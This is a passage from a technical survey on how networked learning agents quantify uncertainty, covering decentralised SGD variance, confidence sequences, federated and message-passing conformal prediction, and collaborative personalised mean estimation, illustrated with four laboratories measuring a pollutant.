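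With *K* agents, *n* steps and step sizes that shrink as *t*^−β, the gap is at most a constant times

√*K* × (*n*^(1/2 − β) + *n*^(β − 1))

The best choice of β is 3/4, which makes the limit proportional to √*K*/*n*^(1/4), where *K* is the number of agents and *n* is the number of steps. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many steps. The limit goes to zero only if *K* grows more slowly than √*n*, so a network of 100 agents needs far more than 10,000 steps.

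The network's layout and the number of local steps, τ, enter through another factor, √τ + 1/√(1 − ρ^(1/τ)), where ρ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix. In the ring of four laboratories, where ρ is 1/3, the factor is 2.2 if they average after every step and 6.3 if they average after every ten. In a ring of 100 agents that average after every step, it is about 29. A poor layout or infrequent averaging delays the point at which an agent can rely on the limiting variance, but does not change that variance.

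Bonnerjee and colleagues simulated ten agents for up to 300 steps. After 300 steps, the gap was 0.11 with 10 local steps between averaging rounds and 0.26 with 100, and it was 0.09 with ρ at 0.1 and 0.29 with ρ at 0.9. They did not measure interval coverage in these simulations, but with a gap of 0.29, a 95% region could contain the truth as little as 66% of the time. In most of these settings the gap was no smaller after 300 steps than after 100, so the runs were probably too short for the theory to describe them well.

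These theorems apply to the average of all the agents' estimates, which no single agent holds. An agent's own estimate also includes its disagreement with that average. Suppose each agent in a ring takes one measurement per step, uses a fixed step size of 0.1 and averages with its neighbours after every step. In a ring of four, disagreement adds 7% to the variance of an agent's latest estimate, and an interval designed for the network average still contains the true value 94% of the time. In a ring of 100, the agent's variance is about 19 times that of the network average, and the same interval contains the true value only about a third of the time. Disagreement shrinks faster than sampling error as the steps get smaller, so it becomes negligible in the limit. At larger step sizes, extra rounds of averaging reduce it, as they do for Langevin samples.

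### Looking after every message

All of these intervals are valid at a single time chosen in advance, but an agent in a network usually updates its interval whenever a message arrives. Suppose laboratory A computes one interval from its own 25 measurements and another after each of its three peers sends its average. Each interval has 95% coverage on its own, but the chance that all of them contain the true level falls with each new interval.

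| Measurements so far | Ordinary 95% interval | Chance that all intervals so far contain the truth | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±3.92 | 95% | ±7.31 |
| 50 | ±2.77 | 92% | ±4.61 |
| 75 | ±2.26 | 89% | ±3.62 |
| 100 | ±1.96 | 87% | ±3.08 |

If an agent computes an interval at 25 equally spaced times, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is about 27%. With 100 intervals it is about 37%, and it approaches 100% as the agent continues. This matters most when the agent uses the interval to decide when to stop. A laboratory that keeps measuring until its interval excludes the safety limit will eventually conclude that the level is above or below the limit, even if it is exactly at the limit.

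*Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the mathematician William Feller's 1940 discussion of extra-sensory perception. Experimenters who kept sampling could turn chance fluctuations into apparent evidence. The statistician Francis Anscombe later called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

An agent that will look at its estimate exactly four times can allow each interval a 1.25% chance of error. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50 and gives intervals of ±5.00 at the first look and ±2.50 at the last. But an agent in a network seldom knows how many messages it will receive.

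### An interval that is valid at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that all contain the truth at once with the stated probability, however often the agent looks. The last column of the table shows one for normal noise with a known standard deviation σ. Its derivation has four steps:

1. Take a candidate level μ, and let *D* be the sum of the differences between the *n* measurements so far and μ. For any number λ, compute exp(λ*D* − λ²σ²*n*/2). This starts at 1. If μ is the true level, each new measurement multiplies it by a factor that averages 1, so its expected value stays at 1.
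2. By a result of the mathematician Jean Ville, a non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, imagine stopping as soon as it reaches 20. Its expected value on stopping is at most 1, and this is at least 20 times the chance of having stopped.
3. Each λ works well only for some values of *n*, so average over all λ, with weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(σ²*r*). Here *r* is a tuning parameter that the agent sets in advance. The average also starts at 1 and keeps an expected value of 1, so Ville's result still applies. It equals √(*r*/(*n* + *r*)) × exp(*D*²/(2σ²(*n* + *r*))).
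4. Keep every level μ for which this average is below 20. These levels form an interval around the mean of the measurements, with half-width

(σ/*n*) × √((*n* + *r*) × (ln((*n* + *r*)/*r*) + 2 ln 20))

With σ = 10, *n* = 25 and *r* = 25, the half-width is 0.4 × √(50 × 6.68) = 7.3, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary interval. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true level is. The weights in step 3 look like a prior, but they affect only the width. With *r* = 25, the sequence is tightest relative to the ordinary interval at around 205 measurements, where it is 1.55 times as wide. A laboratory that expects to stop near 25 measurements could set *r* to 3, which gives a half-width of 6.1 at *n* = 25.

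The guarantee requires each new measurement to be independent of the decision to send it, so it would not hold if a peer sent only surprising readings. The argument also assumes that the agent only adds new evidence to a running total, so it does not directly cover estimates from consensus averaging, where the weights on old data change in every round.

### Deciding when to stop learning

Aolaritei and Jordan (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences*, apply the same idea to a single SGD run. They bound the *excess loss*, which is how much worse the current model is than the best possible one. The model here is a weighted average of the estimates so far. For a convex loss, the following bound holds at every step at once with probability at least 1 − α:

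*U* = [7√(*W* × (ln(2/α) + ln ln(e + *W*))) + *R*² + Σ η²*g*²] / (2 Σ η)

Here η is the size of each step, *g* is the length of each observed slope, and *R* is the width of the region known to contain the answer. *W* is σ²*R*²Σ η², where σ is a known limit on the noise in the slopes. A minimum value for *W* applies early in the run. The agent can compute everything in the formula as it goes, and it stops when *U* falls below its target.

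The bound holds for any convex loss, which makes it very wide. For a laboratory, the excess loss is half the squared distance from the true level, so a bound of 27 corresponds to about ±7.3. If the laboratory knows the level to within a range of 40 units and takes steps of size 1/√*t*, it would need about 60,000 measurements to reach ±7.3, compared with 25 for the normal-mixture sequence.

Aolaritei and colleagues narrowed the bound for losses whose curvature has a known minimum. Their bound limits the squared distance between the latest estimate and the best one. With it, the laboratory would need roughly 150 measurements. In their classification experiment, the new bound was about 100,000 times smaller than a 2012 guarantee that requires the number of steps to be known in advance.

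Both results cover one run of SGD. They extend to a server that averages after every step, because this is equivalent to one run with less noise in the slopes. On a graph, the agents compute their slopes at different estimates, so for most losses the average of those slopes is a biased estimate of the slope at the average estimate. Both proofs require an unbiased estimate. An agent on a graph would also need a bound, valid at every step, on how far its own estimate is from the network average.

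## How can agents pool calibration data to make prediction sets with guaranteed coverage?

Most of the intervals so far depend on a normal limit or a known noise level, but conformal prediction needs neither. It produces a prediction set, which contains the plausible answers for the next case. The set is usually an interval if the answer is a number, and a list such as "melanoma or benign mole" if the answer is a label. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces larger sets.

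### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is *split conformal prediction*. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction*, describe the steps an agent takes:

1. It sets aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in training the model.
2. It gives each case a score that measures how wrong the model was. For a number, this can be the distance between the prediction and the outcome. For a label, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
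3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold. Here 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. For a new case, it includes every possible answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 50 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the agent uses the 46th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, the set for a new case contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 3%.

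The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so that the 51 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take each rank from 1 to 51. The set contains the correct answer if the new score is no higher than the 46th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 46 or lower, with probability 46/51, or 90.2%. In general, coverage is *r*/(*n* + 1) for rank *r*, and ties between scores can only raise it. With fewer than nine calibration cases, a target of 90% requires a rank above *n*, so the agent has to include every possible answer.

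The four laboratories could use this method for their next measurement. Suppose each had an exactly correct forecast of the pollutant level before it took its 25 measurements. For a 95% interval, a laboratory on its own would have to use the largest of its 25 errors, which gives about ±22.5 on average. The four together would use the 96th smallest of their 100 errors, which gives about ±20.0. A laboratory that knew the noise was normal with a standard deviation of 10 would report ±19.6.

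### Why 50 cases are too few

The 90.2% is an average over all the calibration samples an agent might have drawn, but the agent has only one sample. If its 50 cases happen to be easy, its threshold will be too low and its sets will miss the true answer too often from then on.

*Achieved coverage* is the share of future cases that the sets from one particular calibration sample will cover. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its exact distribution when the scores are independent, come from one distribution and have no ties. For each calibration score, the share of future scores below it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Achieved coverage is the *r*th smallest of these *n* shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *n* − *r* + 1, whatever the model or the data. Its mean is *r*/(*n* + 1) and its variance is *r*(*n* + 1 − *r*)/((*n* +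 1)²(*n* + 2)).

| Target coverage of 90% | 50 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the threshold | 46th | 901st |
| Average achieved coverage | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation of achieved coverage | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Range that holds achieved coverage 95% of the time | 81% to 97% | 88% to 92% |
| Chance of achieved coverage below 85% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| Rank that gives 95% confidence of at least 90% | 49th | 916th |
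| Average achieved coverage at that rank | 96.1% | 91.5% |

The last two rows are for an agent that wants calibration-conditional coverage, a guarantee for the calibration sample it actually drew. *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule. The agent picks the lowest rank for which the Beta distribution puts at most 5% of its probability below 90%. With 50 cases this is the second-largest score, so the sets are usually much larger than they need to be. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score does not meet the condition.

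Twenty agents with 50 cases each have 1,000 cases between them. If the cases are comparable, pooling the scores cuts the variation in achieved coverage by more than three quarters. The stronger guarantee then requires only slightly larger prediction sets.

### Pooling through a server

Agents often hold different kinds of cases. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each of 20 agents held photographs from five classes. A threshold set from one agent's scores gave the target coverage on that agent's cases but not on all the agents' cases combined.

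They therefore replaced exchangeability with a weaker assumption, *partial exchangeability*. A new case comes from agent *k* with a certain probability, and it is then exchangeable with that agent's calibration cases. The assumption does not require one agent's cases to resemble another's. For *K* agents with *N* calibration cases in total, the server takes as its threshold the score at rank

(1 − α)(*N* + *K*), rounded up.

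For 20 agents with 50 calibration cases each, the rank is 0.9 × (1,000 + 20) = 918, so the server uses the 918th smallest of the 1,000 scores. For the guarantee to hold, the probability that a new case comes from agent *k* must be proportional to that agent's number of calibration cases plus one. Here that probability is 51/1,020 for each agent.

To see why this works, suppose every agent holds one extra case, which makes 1,020 in total. The new case is one of these extra cases, and it belongs to each agent with probability 51/1,020. It is equally likely to occupy any of the 51 places in that agent's list, so it is equally likely to be any of the 1,020 cases and has a 90% chance of being among the 918 with the smallest scores. The server doesn't have the 20 extra scores, but leaving them out can't lower the 918th smallest score, so coverage is at least 90%.

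Lu and colleagues also proved that coverage exceeds the target by at most *K*/(*N* + *K*), which is 2 percentage points here, if no two scores are equal. The extra coverage comes from allowing for differences between the agents' data. If their data were alike, the 918th score would cover 91.7% of cases, while the 901st would be enough to cover 90%. The excess can be larger when each agent has few cases. Twenty agents with five cases each would need the 108th smallest of 100 scores, so they would have to include every possible answer. A single agent with the same 100 cases would have enough to avoid this.

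The weights in the blend can also be wrong. If every agent's true share might be up to 5% smaller than assumed, for example 4.75% instead of 5%, the server can still guarantee 90% coverage by using the 967th score.

Agents can send compressed summaries of their scores instead of the individual scores. Lu and colleagues used a summary called a T-Digest, which gave nearly the same threshold as the full list of scores. Averaging the agents' own thresholds gave the wrong coverage.

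Pooling calibration data cannot make up for a poor model, which needs larger prediction sets to reach the same coverage. On CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues obtained 90% coverage with three models. The sets contained 17.3 labels on average with standard federated training, 5.6 with a training method designed for agents whose data differ, and 4.8 with a model trained on all the data in one place.

### One number from each agent

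Humbert and colleagues' 2023 method needs only one message from each agent. Every agent sends its ℓth smallest score, and the server takes the *k*th smallest of these, a *quantile of quantiles*. If all the data come from the same distribution, coverage depends only on ℓ, *k*, the number of agents and the number of cases each one holds. The server can therefore choose ℓ and *k* before it sees any scores.

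If 20 agents have 50 calibration cases each, each agent could send the server its 46th smallest score, the threshold it would use on its own. The server could then use the 10th smallest of these 20 scores as the shared threshold. Coverage would average about 90.4%, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Pooling all 1,000 scores would lower the standard deviation only to 0.9 points, so sending one score per agent gives most of the benefit of pooling.

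On five real data sets, Humbert and colleagues got intervals with nearly the same coverage and length as those from centralised data. Averaging the agents' thresholds gave longer intervals, partly because one agent with a few extreme errors can greatly raise the average. Their 2024 paper gives faster ways to choose ℓ and *k* and extends the method to calibration-conditional coverage. It proves that the excess coverage then shrinks at the same rate, up to a constant, as with centralised data.

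The method's coverage calculation holds only if all agents' data come from the same distribution. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) warns that such one-shot methods can miss their target coverage badly when agents see different kinds of cases.

### Finding the threshold without a server

Many networks have no server to collect the scores. Wen, Xing and Simeone (2025), in *Distributed Conformal Prediction via Message Passing*, proposed two methods for agents on a graph to approximate Lu and colleagues' threshold by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The agents share one trained model, and all make prediction sets for the same new input, such as an observation that every sensor in a network receives.

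The *quantile method* finds the 918th score by minimising the *pinball loss*. For a candidate threshold, this loss adds 0.918 per unit of distance for every score above the threshold and 0.082 for every score below it. Minimising the loss therefore pulls the threshold up with a force of 0.918 for each score above it and down with a force of 0.082 for each score below it. These forces balance when 918 scores lie below the threshold and 82 lie above it.

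Each agent can compute the loss only for its own scores. It keeps an estimate of the threshold and penalties for disagreeing with its neighbours. In each round, it adjusts its estimate to reduce the sum of its loss and its penalties, then sends the new estimate, a single number, to its neighbours. This procedure is called the alternating direction method of multipliers.

The pinball loss has sharp corners, which make the procedure slow. Wen and colleagues smooth the corners and add a term that pulls every estimate towards a guess, *s*₀. The estimates then converge much faster, but to a value slightly different from the 918th score. The agents average their final estimates and add two allowances to the result:

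- The allowance for the altered loss is √(2*n* ln 2/(μκ) + ε₀²). Here *n* is the total number of scores, κ measures how sharp the corners remain and μ is the strength of the pull. The agents choose ε₀ as an upper limit on the distance between their guess and the true threshold.
- The allowance for unfinished communication is a constant times (1 + δ)^(−(*T* − 1)/2) after *T* rounds. The number δ is larger for better-connected graphs. The constant depends on how far the agents started from the solution, which they do not know in advance.

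If both allowances are large enough, the threshold is at least the 918th score, and Lu and colleagues' theorem guarantees 90% coverage. With the settings in the main experiment, the first allowance is about 0.10, nearly all of it from ε₀, so the guarantee depends on a limit that the agents have to guess.

### The histogram method

In the *histogram method*, each agent rounds its scores, which must lie between 0 and 1, up to the nearest of *M* levels. It then records the share of its scores at each level. The agents use consensus averaging on these shares, weighted by their numbers of cases, so that everyone's histogram approaches the histogram of all the scores. Each agent then takes as its threshold the lowest level at which the running total of shares reaches 0.918 + ε. The allowance ε covers the remaining disagreement between agents. For *K* agents with equal numbers of cases, it simplifies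 to

ε = 2√(*KM*) × ρ^*T*

where ρ is the factor by which each round of averaging shrinks the disagreement. The agents can estimate ρ themselves, so they do not have to guess anything about the threshold.

This allowance is a worst case, and it is very large at first. With 20 agents and 1,000 levels, it starts at 283, and an agent must include every label as long as 0.918 + ε is above 1. The next table applies the formula to the five graphs that Wen and colleagues tested, using their averaging weights.

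| Graph of 20 agents | ρ | Rounds before an agent can exclude any label |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.988 | 658 |
| Ring | 0.952 | 167 |
| Star | 0.905 | 82 |
| Torus (a 4 by 5 grid whose edges wrap round) | 0.693 | 23 |
| Complete (every agent linked to every other) | 0 | 1 |

The main test of this method ran for 150 rounds. According to the formula, that is too few for a chain or ring of 20 agents to exclude any labels. Coverage would still be at least 90%, but only because the sets would contain all 100 labels.

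In the histogram method, each agent sends 1,000 numbers per round, compared with one in the quantile method. Each agent sent 150,000 numbers over the 150 rounds of the histogram test, while the quantile test took 1,500 over its 1,500 rounds. In such a small network, the agents could instead forward every score once with a label for its source, which would take about 1,000 scores per agent and give the exact threshold. Forwarding takes a lot of communication when agents have many cases, whereas the size of a histogram message does not depend on the number of cases. But the histograms do not protect privacy much here, because each agent sends its own histogram in the first round, and its neighbours can read its 50 scores from it to the nearest 0.001.

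### The test on CIFAR-100

Wen and colleagues gave each of 20 devices 50 calibration photographs from five classes that no other device had. They averaged the results over 10 random draws of the calibration data.

With a suitable guess and ε₀ = 0.1, the quantile method reached the target coverage on all five graphs. The sets were larger on poorly connected graphs, where agents had to make a larger allowance for unfinished communication. On the complete graph, 1,500 rounds were enough to match the set size of centralised conformal prediction, and the other graphs matched it with more rounds. The histogram method also reached its target on every graph, but needed more rounds to give small sets on poorly connected graphs.

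To test what happens when the tuning assumption fails, Wen and colleagues set the guess *s*₀ to −10 for the 90% target, although the scores cannot be negative, and ran the method as if this guess were within 0.0001 of the true threshold. The guess pulled the estimates down, the allowance was far too small to compensate, and coverage fell below the target on some graphs. The failure was clearest on well-connected graphs, which Wen and colleagues attribute to errors compounding faster there. Judging by the formula, another reason may be that poorly connected graphs have a larger allowance for unfinished communication, which offsets part of the error.

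This guess was deliberately absurd, but a reasonable setting can fail too. In random graphs of 20 to 80 agents, an ε₀ of 1 was a valid limit at every size, while an ε₀ of 0.1 stopped being valid as the network grew. Agents that tune the method on a small network therefore cannot assume that the same setting will be valid in a larger one.

Wen and colleagues also compared the two methods on the torus when each agent sent the same number of bits. With good settings, the quantile method gave smaller sets, except when agents stored numbers with only 16 bits, too few for it to find a good solution. With bad settings, it missed its coverage target even at high precision. The histogram method kept its coverage in all these tests.

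On a star, where methods that need a server also work, they compared four methods at a target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average labels per set (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile method | 91.3% | 11.4 |
| Histogram method | 92.0% | 12.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 91.8% | 12.0 |
| Quantile of quantiles | 99.6% | 45.3 |

The first three methods perform about equally well. In theory, the quantile method's threshold should never be below that of Lu and colleagues, so its slightly smaller sets must come from different random draws or from a smaller allowance than the theorem requires. The quantile of quantiles assumes that the agents' data are alike, and here they were not. It was conservative in this test, but its sets were nearly four times as large as the other methods' sets.

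### Whose cases the guarantee covers

Lu and colleagues guarantee mixture coverage, which means coverage for a new case drawn from a blend of the agents' data, with each agent weighted by its number of calibration cases plus one. Both of Wen and colleagues' methods inherit this guarantee. In the CIFAR-100 test, the new photograph was equally likely to come from any of the 20 devices.

The guarantee does not hold for each agent separately, so a device whose five classes are hard to recognise may get much less than 90% coverage on its own photographs. A later section describes how an agent can weight its peers' scores to get a guarantee for its own cases.

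The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples, so coverage from a single sample can fall below the target. Pooling 1,000 scores makes a large shortfall unlikely, but the Beta distribution in the first table is exact only if the scores are independent and come from the same distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) bounds how far achieved coverage can depart from the Beta distribution when those conditions fail.

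The agents must also send true scores, because agents that report only zeros lower the threshold and make everyone's prediction sets too small (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026, *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*).

A set of 1,000 dependent scores may contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. When robots work together, one robot's error can cause another's, and a gust of wind can disturb them all. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) therefore computes one score per mission for each class of robot, such as ground or aerial robots. If at least four of five robots must stay within their error limits, the mission's score is the fourth-smallest robot error. The robots find these scores and the threshold by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and they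 can compute a safe upper limit on the threshold after any fixed number of rounds. The guarantee is calibration-conditional and applies to each class of robot separately. Twenty robots of one class that have completed 50 missions together have 50 calibration scores instead of 1,000, so their achieved coverage varies as much as that of a single agent with 50 cases.

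## How should an agent judge its uncertainty when its peers' data differ from its own?

The laboratories' pooled interval of ±1.96 is for a level that all four bays share. Suppose that laboratory A wants to know the level in its own bay, and that the level in each of the other three bays is *d* units higher. The average of all 100 measurements still has a standard error of 1. But three quarters of the data come from bays with a different level, so the average is also too high by 0.75*d*. This systematic error is its *bias*. The mean squared error of the pooled average combines the two:

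mean squared error = 1² + (0.75*d*)²

A's own average has no bias, so its mean squared error is 2² = 4. Pooling is equally accurate when *d* is 2.31, more accurate when *d* is smaller, and less accurate when *d* is larger. The next table lists the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Gap *d* | Typical error of the pooled average | Standard error A would claim | Coverage of the pooled ±1.96 interval |
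|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 88% |
| 2.31 | 2.00 | 1 | 59% |
| 4 | 3.16 | 1 | 15% |

At a gap of 2.31, A loses no accuracy by pooling, but its 95% interval contains the true level only 59% of the time. Coverage is this low because the standard error leaves out the bias, which accounts for three quarters of the mean squared error.

As with the faulty instrument, more data does not remove the bias. If each peer took 2,500 measurements, the pooled interval would shrink to ±0.23, but its centre would still be about 2.3 units too high.

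Medical researchers face the same choice when they have a small randomised trial and a large set of patient records that may be biased. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) derived the formula above for this case in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*. They showed that when the records greatly outnumber the trial data, pooling helps only if the bias is smaller than the standard error of the trial alone. For A, that threshold would be a gap of 2.

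### Finding peers with the same mean

An agent that does not know the gaps can try to work out which peers share its mean. Asadi, Bellet and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation*, proposed an algorithm for this called ColME. The agents fall into classes with equal means, but nobody knows how many classes there are or who belongs to which. At each time step, every agent does the following:

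1. It takes a new measurement and updates its own average.
2. It asks one other agent for its current average and its number of measurements. It goes through the agents in turn, skipping those it currently believes to be different.
3. For each peer, it computes the *optimistic distance*, |own average − peer's average| − β(own count) − β(peer's count), where β(*n*) is the half-width of a confidence interval based on *n* measurements.
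4. It keeps every peer whose optimistic distance is zero or less, and averages its own and the kept peers' results, weighted by their numbers of measurements.

The optimistic distance is positive only when the two confidence intervals do not overlap. With high probability, it is no larger than the true gap, so an agent keeps a peer until the data show that their means differ.

The intervals are confidence sequences, so an agent can check them after every measurement. Asadi and colleagues proved that if the noise is no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, then with high probability every agent eventually identifies its class and never revises that answer. This takes at most one step per other agent after β falls below a quarter of the smallest gap to another class. From then on, the agent's estimate improves almost as fast as if it had known its class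 from the start.

The laboratories can first apply the rule with ordinary 95% intervals. With 25 measurements each, both half-widths are 3.92, so A drops a peer only if their averages differ by more than 7.84. The difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.83. At a true gap of 2.31, A drops a given peer about 2.5% of the time and keeps all three at least 92% of the time. Even if A's interval contained the true level every time it dropped a peer, coverage could not exceed 67%. At a true gap of 4, A would drop a given peer 9% of the time, and coverage could not exceed 41%.

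A less cautious rule does not help much. A standard test at the 5% level would drop a peer if the averages differed by more than 5.54, which happens about 13% of the time when the true gap is 2.31. It would also drop more peers that share A's level.

The intervals in the proof are wider still, because they have to hold for all agents at all times. With four laboratories and a risk setting of 5%, β(25) is 8.2, so A would drop a peer only if their averages differed by more than 16.4. The proof guarantees that two laboratories 2.31 units apart will recognise the difference after about 6,500 measurements each. By then, A's own measurements give an interval of ±0.24, so A hardly needs peers to estimate its level to within 2 units. More generally, Asadi and colleagues found that collaboration speeds up learning when an agent wants an accuracy finer than the gap between classes. Their theorem does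 not cover the period before the classes are clear, and they note that any algorithm that combines data without knowing the classes is biased early on.

The ColME experiments used 200 simulated agents in three classes, with means of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the average number of steps until an agent's error stayed below a given size. The "aggressive" version counts a peer only if its interval overlaps the agent's own by a wide margin, and gives more weight to peers with greater overlap.

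| Method | Steps to an error of 0.1 | Steps to an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Own measurements only | 41 | 4,494 |
| ColME | 405 | 894 |
| ColME, aggressive version | 56 | 335 |
| Classes known in advance | 5 | 98 |

ColME took ten times as long as an agent working alone to reach an error of 0.1, because the agents were still averaging in data from other classes. It reached 0.01 five times as fast. The aggressive version was nearly as good as working alone at 0.1 and much better at 0.01, but the proofs do not cover it. These figures all measure the error of the estimates, and Asadi and colleagues did not test whether an interval around the combined estimate would contain the agent's true mean.

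In their extension to classes whose means are similar but not equal, each agent estimates the average of its class instead of its own mean. A laboratory would estimate the average level across all the bays that resemble its own, and an interval for that average may not cover the level in its own bay.

### Larger networks and other signs of difference

In ColME, every agent must remember the averages of all the others and eventually contact each of them, which is impractical in a large network. In *Scalable Decentralized Algorithms for Online Personalized Mean Estimation*, Galante, Neglia and Leonardi (2024) placed the agents on a random graph in which each has a fixed number of neighbours. Agents apply the same overlap test, but only to their neighbours, and cut the link to any that fail. They then share data over the remaining links using one of two methods. In B-ColME, agents pass on sums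 and counts of measurements over a limited number of links. In C-ColME, they use a form of consensus averaging that keeps mixing in each agent's latest local average.

If one agent keeps a link to the wrong class, it can distort the estimates of every agent connected to it, so the intervals have to be wide enough to protect the whole connected group. B-ColME can also count measurements twice if they reach an agent by two routes, so Galante and colleagues limit how far the sums travel.

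The paper's simulation had 10,000 agents in two equally likely classes, each agent with ten neighbours. C-ColME's estimates began to improve as soon as agents cut the first wrong links, while B-ColME's did not improve until about 90% of the wrong links were gone. Both were faster than ColME but ended with a larger error, because each agent learned from a smaller group. B-ColME's sums travelled over four links in this test. The paper's rule for avoiding double counting allows only one link for a network of this size, so some measurements were probably counted more than once.

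Agents can also compare other statistics as well as their averages. In *Multifold Confidence Intervals in Collaborative Mean Estimation (ColME) Using Sample Statistics* (Stanković, 2026), an agent cuts its link to a peer if their intervals for the mean, the standard deviation or the *kurtosis* (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) do not overlap. The agent estimates its noise level from the differences between successive measurements, in which the unknown mean cancels out. Asadi and colleagues and Galante and colleagues had assumed that agents know the noise level.

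In one of Stanković's examples, two classes have means of 0.9 and 1.1 and standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.8. Separating the classes would take about 4,265 measurements using intervals for the mean, but only about 416 using intervals for the standard deviation. In simulations with 1,000 agents, it took about 1,000 steps for the estimates to come close to those of agents that were given their classes.

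This works when a difference in spread or shape accompanies a difference in mean. If a peer measures the same level with a noisier instrument, the test discards a useful peer. If the four laboratories have different levels but identical instruments, the extra comparisons don't reveal the difference.

### Assuming how much agents vary

A selection rule treats each peer as either the same or different. A *hierarchical model* assumes instead that all the agents differ somewhat, and it gives each peer partial weight. Suppose that the levels in the bays vary around an unknown common mean, following a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, which one can call the *spread*. Each laboratory's average then varies around the common mean with a variance of 4 + τ², where 4 comes from measurement noise and τ² from real differences between bays. The share due to noise is

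*B* = 4/(4 + τ²)

With a diffuse prior on the common mean, Bayes' rule moves A's average a fraction *B* of the way towards the average of all four laboratories. If A knew the common mean exactly, the posterior variance would be 4(1 − *B*). Uncertainty about the common mean adds *B*² × (4 + τ²)/4, which equals *B*, so the total is 4 − 3*B*.

If the spread is 2, *B* is 1/2 and the variance is 2.5, so A's standard error is 1.58. It would be 1 if A assumed that all bays were alike, and 2 if A used only its own data. If the laboratories' averages are 52, 56, 51 and 57, their mean is 54 and A reports 53 ± 3.10, where the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

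A spread of 2 also means that A's level typically differs from the average level of its three peers by 2.31, the gap at which pooling is as accurate as using A's data alone. Both options have a typical error of 2 here, so partial weighting is better than either.

The standard error of 1.58 depends on the assumed spread. The last two columns of the next table show how often, on average across agents, the interval contains an agent's own level when the true spread of levels is 2 or 4.

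| Assumed spread | Weight on A's own data | 95% interval | Coverage if the true spread is 2 | Coverage if the true spread is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all bays alike) | 25% | ±1.96 | 67% | 41% |
| 1 | 40% | ±2.48 | 84% | 60% |
| 2 | 62.5% | ±3.10 | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 85% | ±3.61 | 96% | 95% |
| No limit | 100% | ±3.92 | 95% | 95% |

An agent that underestimates the spread will be overconfident, whereas overestimating it only makes the interval wider than necessary. Four laboratories are too few to estimate the spread reliably from their own data. Their averages of 52, 56, 51 and 57 have a sample variance of 8.67. Subtracting the noise variance of 4 leaves 4.67, whose square root suggests a spread of about 2.2. But the 95% confidence interval for the spread runs from 0 to about 11, which includes every row of the table except the last.

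A Bayesian agent can put a prior on the spread and average over its possible values. With only four agents, the prior largely determines the width of the interval.

### Why an honest interval cannot adapt

Ideally, an agent's interval would be short when its peers turn out to be similar and long when they do not. Something close to this is possible for a point estimate. Chen and colleagues proposed *anchored thresholding*, a method an agent can use without knowing how much its peers differ from it. The agent takes the difference between its own average and its peers' average and reduces it by an allowance for chance. It treats the remainder as the peers' bias, corrects their average for it, and then pools the corrected average with its own.

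Suppose A has an average of 52 and sets the allowance at one standard error of the difference, which is 2.31. If the peers' average is 54, the difference is within the allowance, so A pools as usual and gets 53.5. If the peers' average is 57, A attributes 2.69 of the difference to bias and gets 53.7. It would get 53.7 even if the peers' average were 77, because the peers can move A's estimate by at most about 1.7. Chen and colleagues proved that, with a larger allowance that grows slowly with the sample size, the estimate is nearly as accurate as the best one possible when a limit on the bias is known.

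They also proved that, in general, no confidence interval can adapt in this way. An interval is *honest* if its coverage is at least 95% in every situation the agent considers possible. Suppose A has an honest interval and knows nothing about the gaps. Compare two situations. In the first, the level is 50 in all four bays. In the second, it is 52 in A's bay and 50 in the others.

1. The peers' data follow the same distribution in both situations, so only A's 25 measurements can help to tell them apart. The two possible levels for A are just one standard error apart.
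2. Because the situations are so similar, no event can be more than 38 percentage points more likely in one than in the other.
3. In the second situation, the interval must contain 52 at least 95% of the time. In the first, it must therefore contain 52 at least 57% of the time.
4. In the first situation, it must also contain 50 at least 95% of the time. So it contains both numbers at least 52% of the time, and is then at least 2 units long.

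This argument does not depend on how many measurements the peers took. Repeating it for every possible level in A's bay, using the most powerful test each time, shows that an honest interval has an average length of at least 6.66 when all the levels are equal, compared with 7.84 for the interval from A's own data. Peers of unknown similarity can therefore shorten A's interval by at most 15%, even if they have a million measurements and are in fact identical to A.

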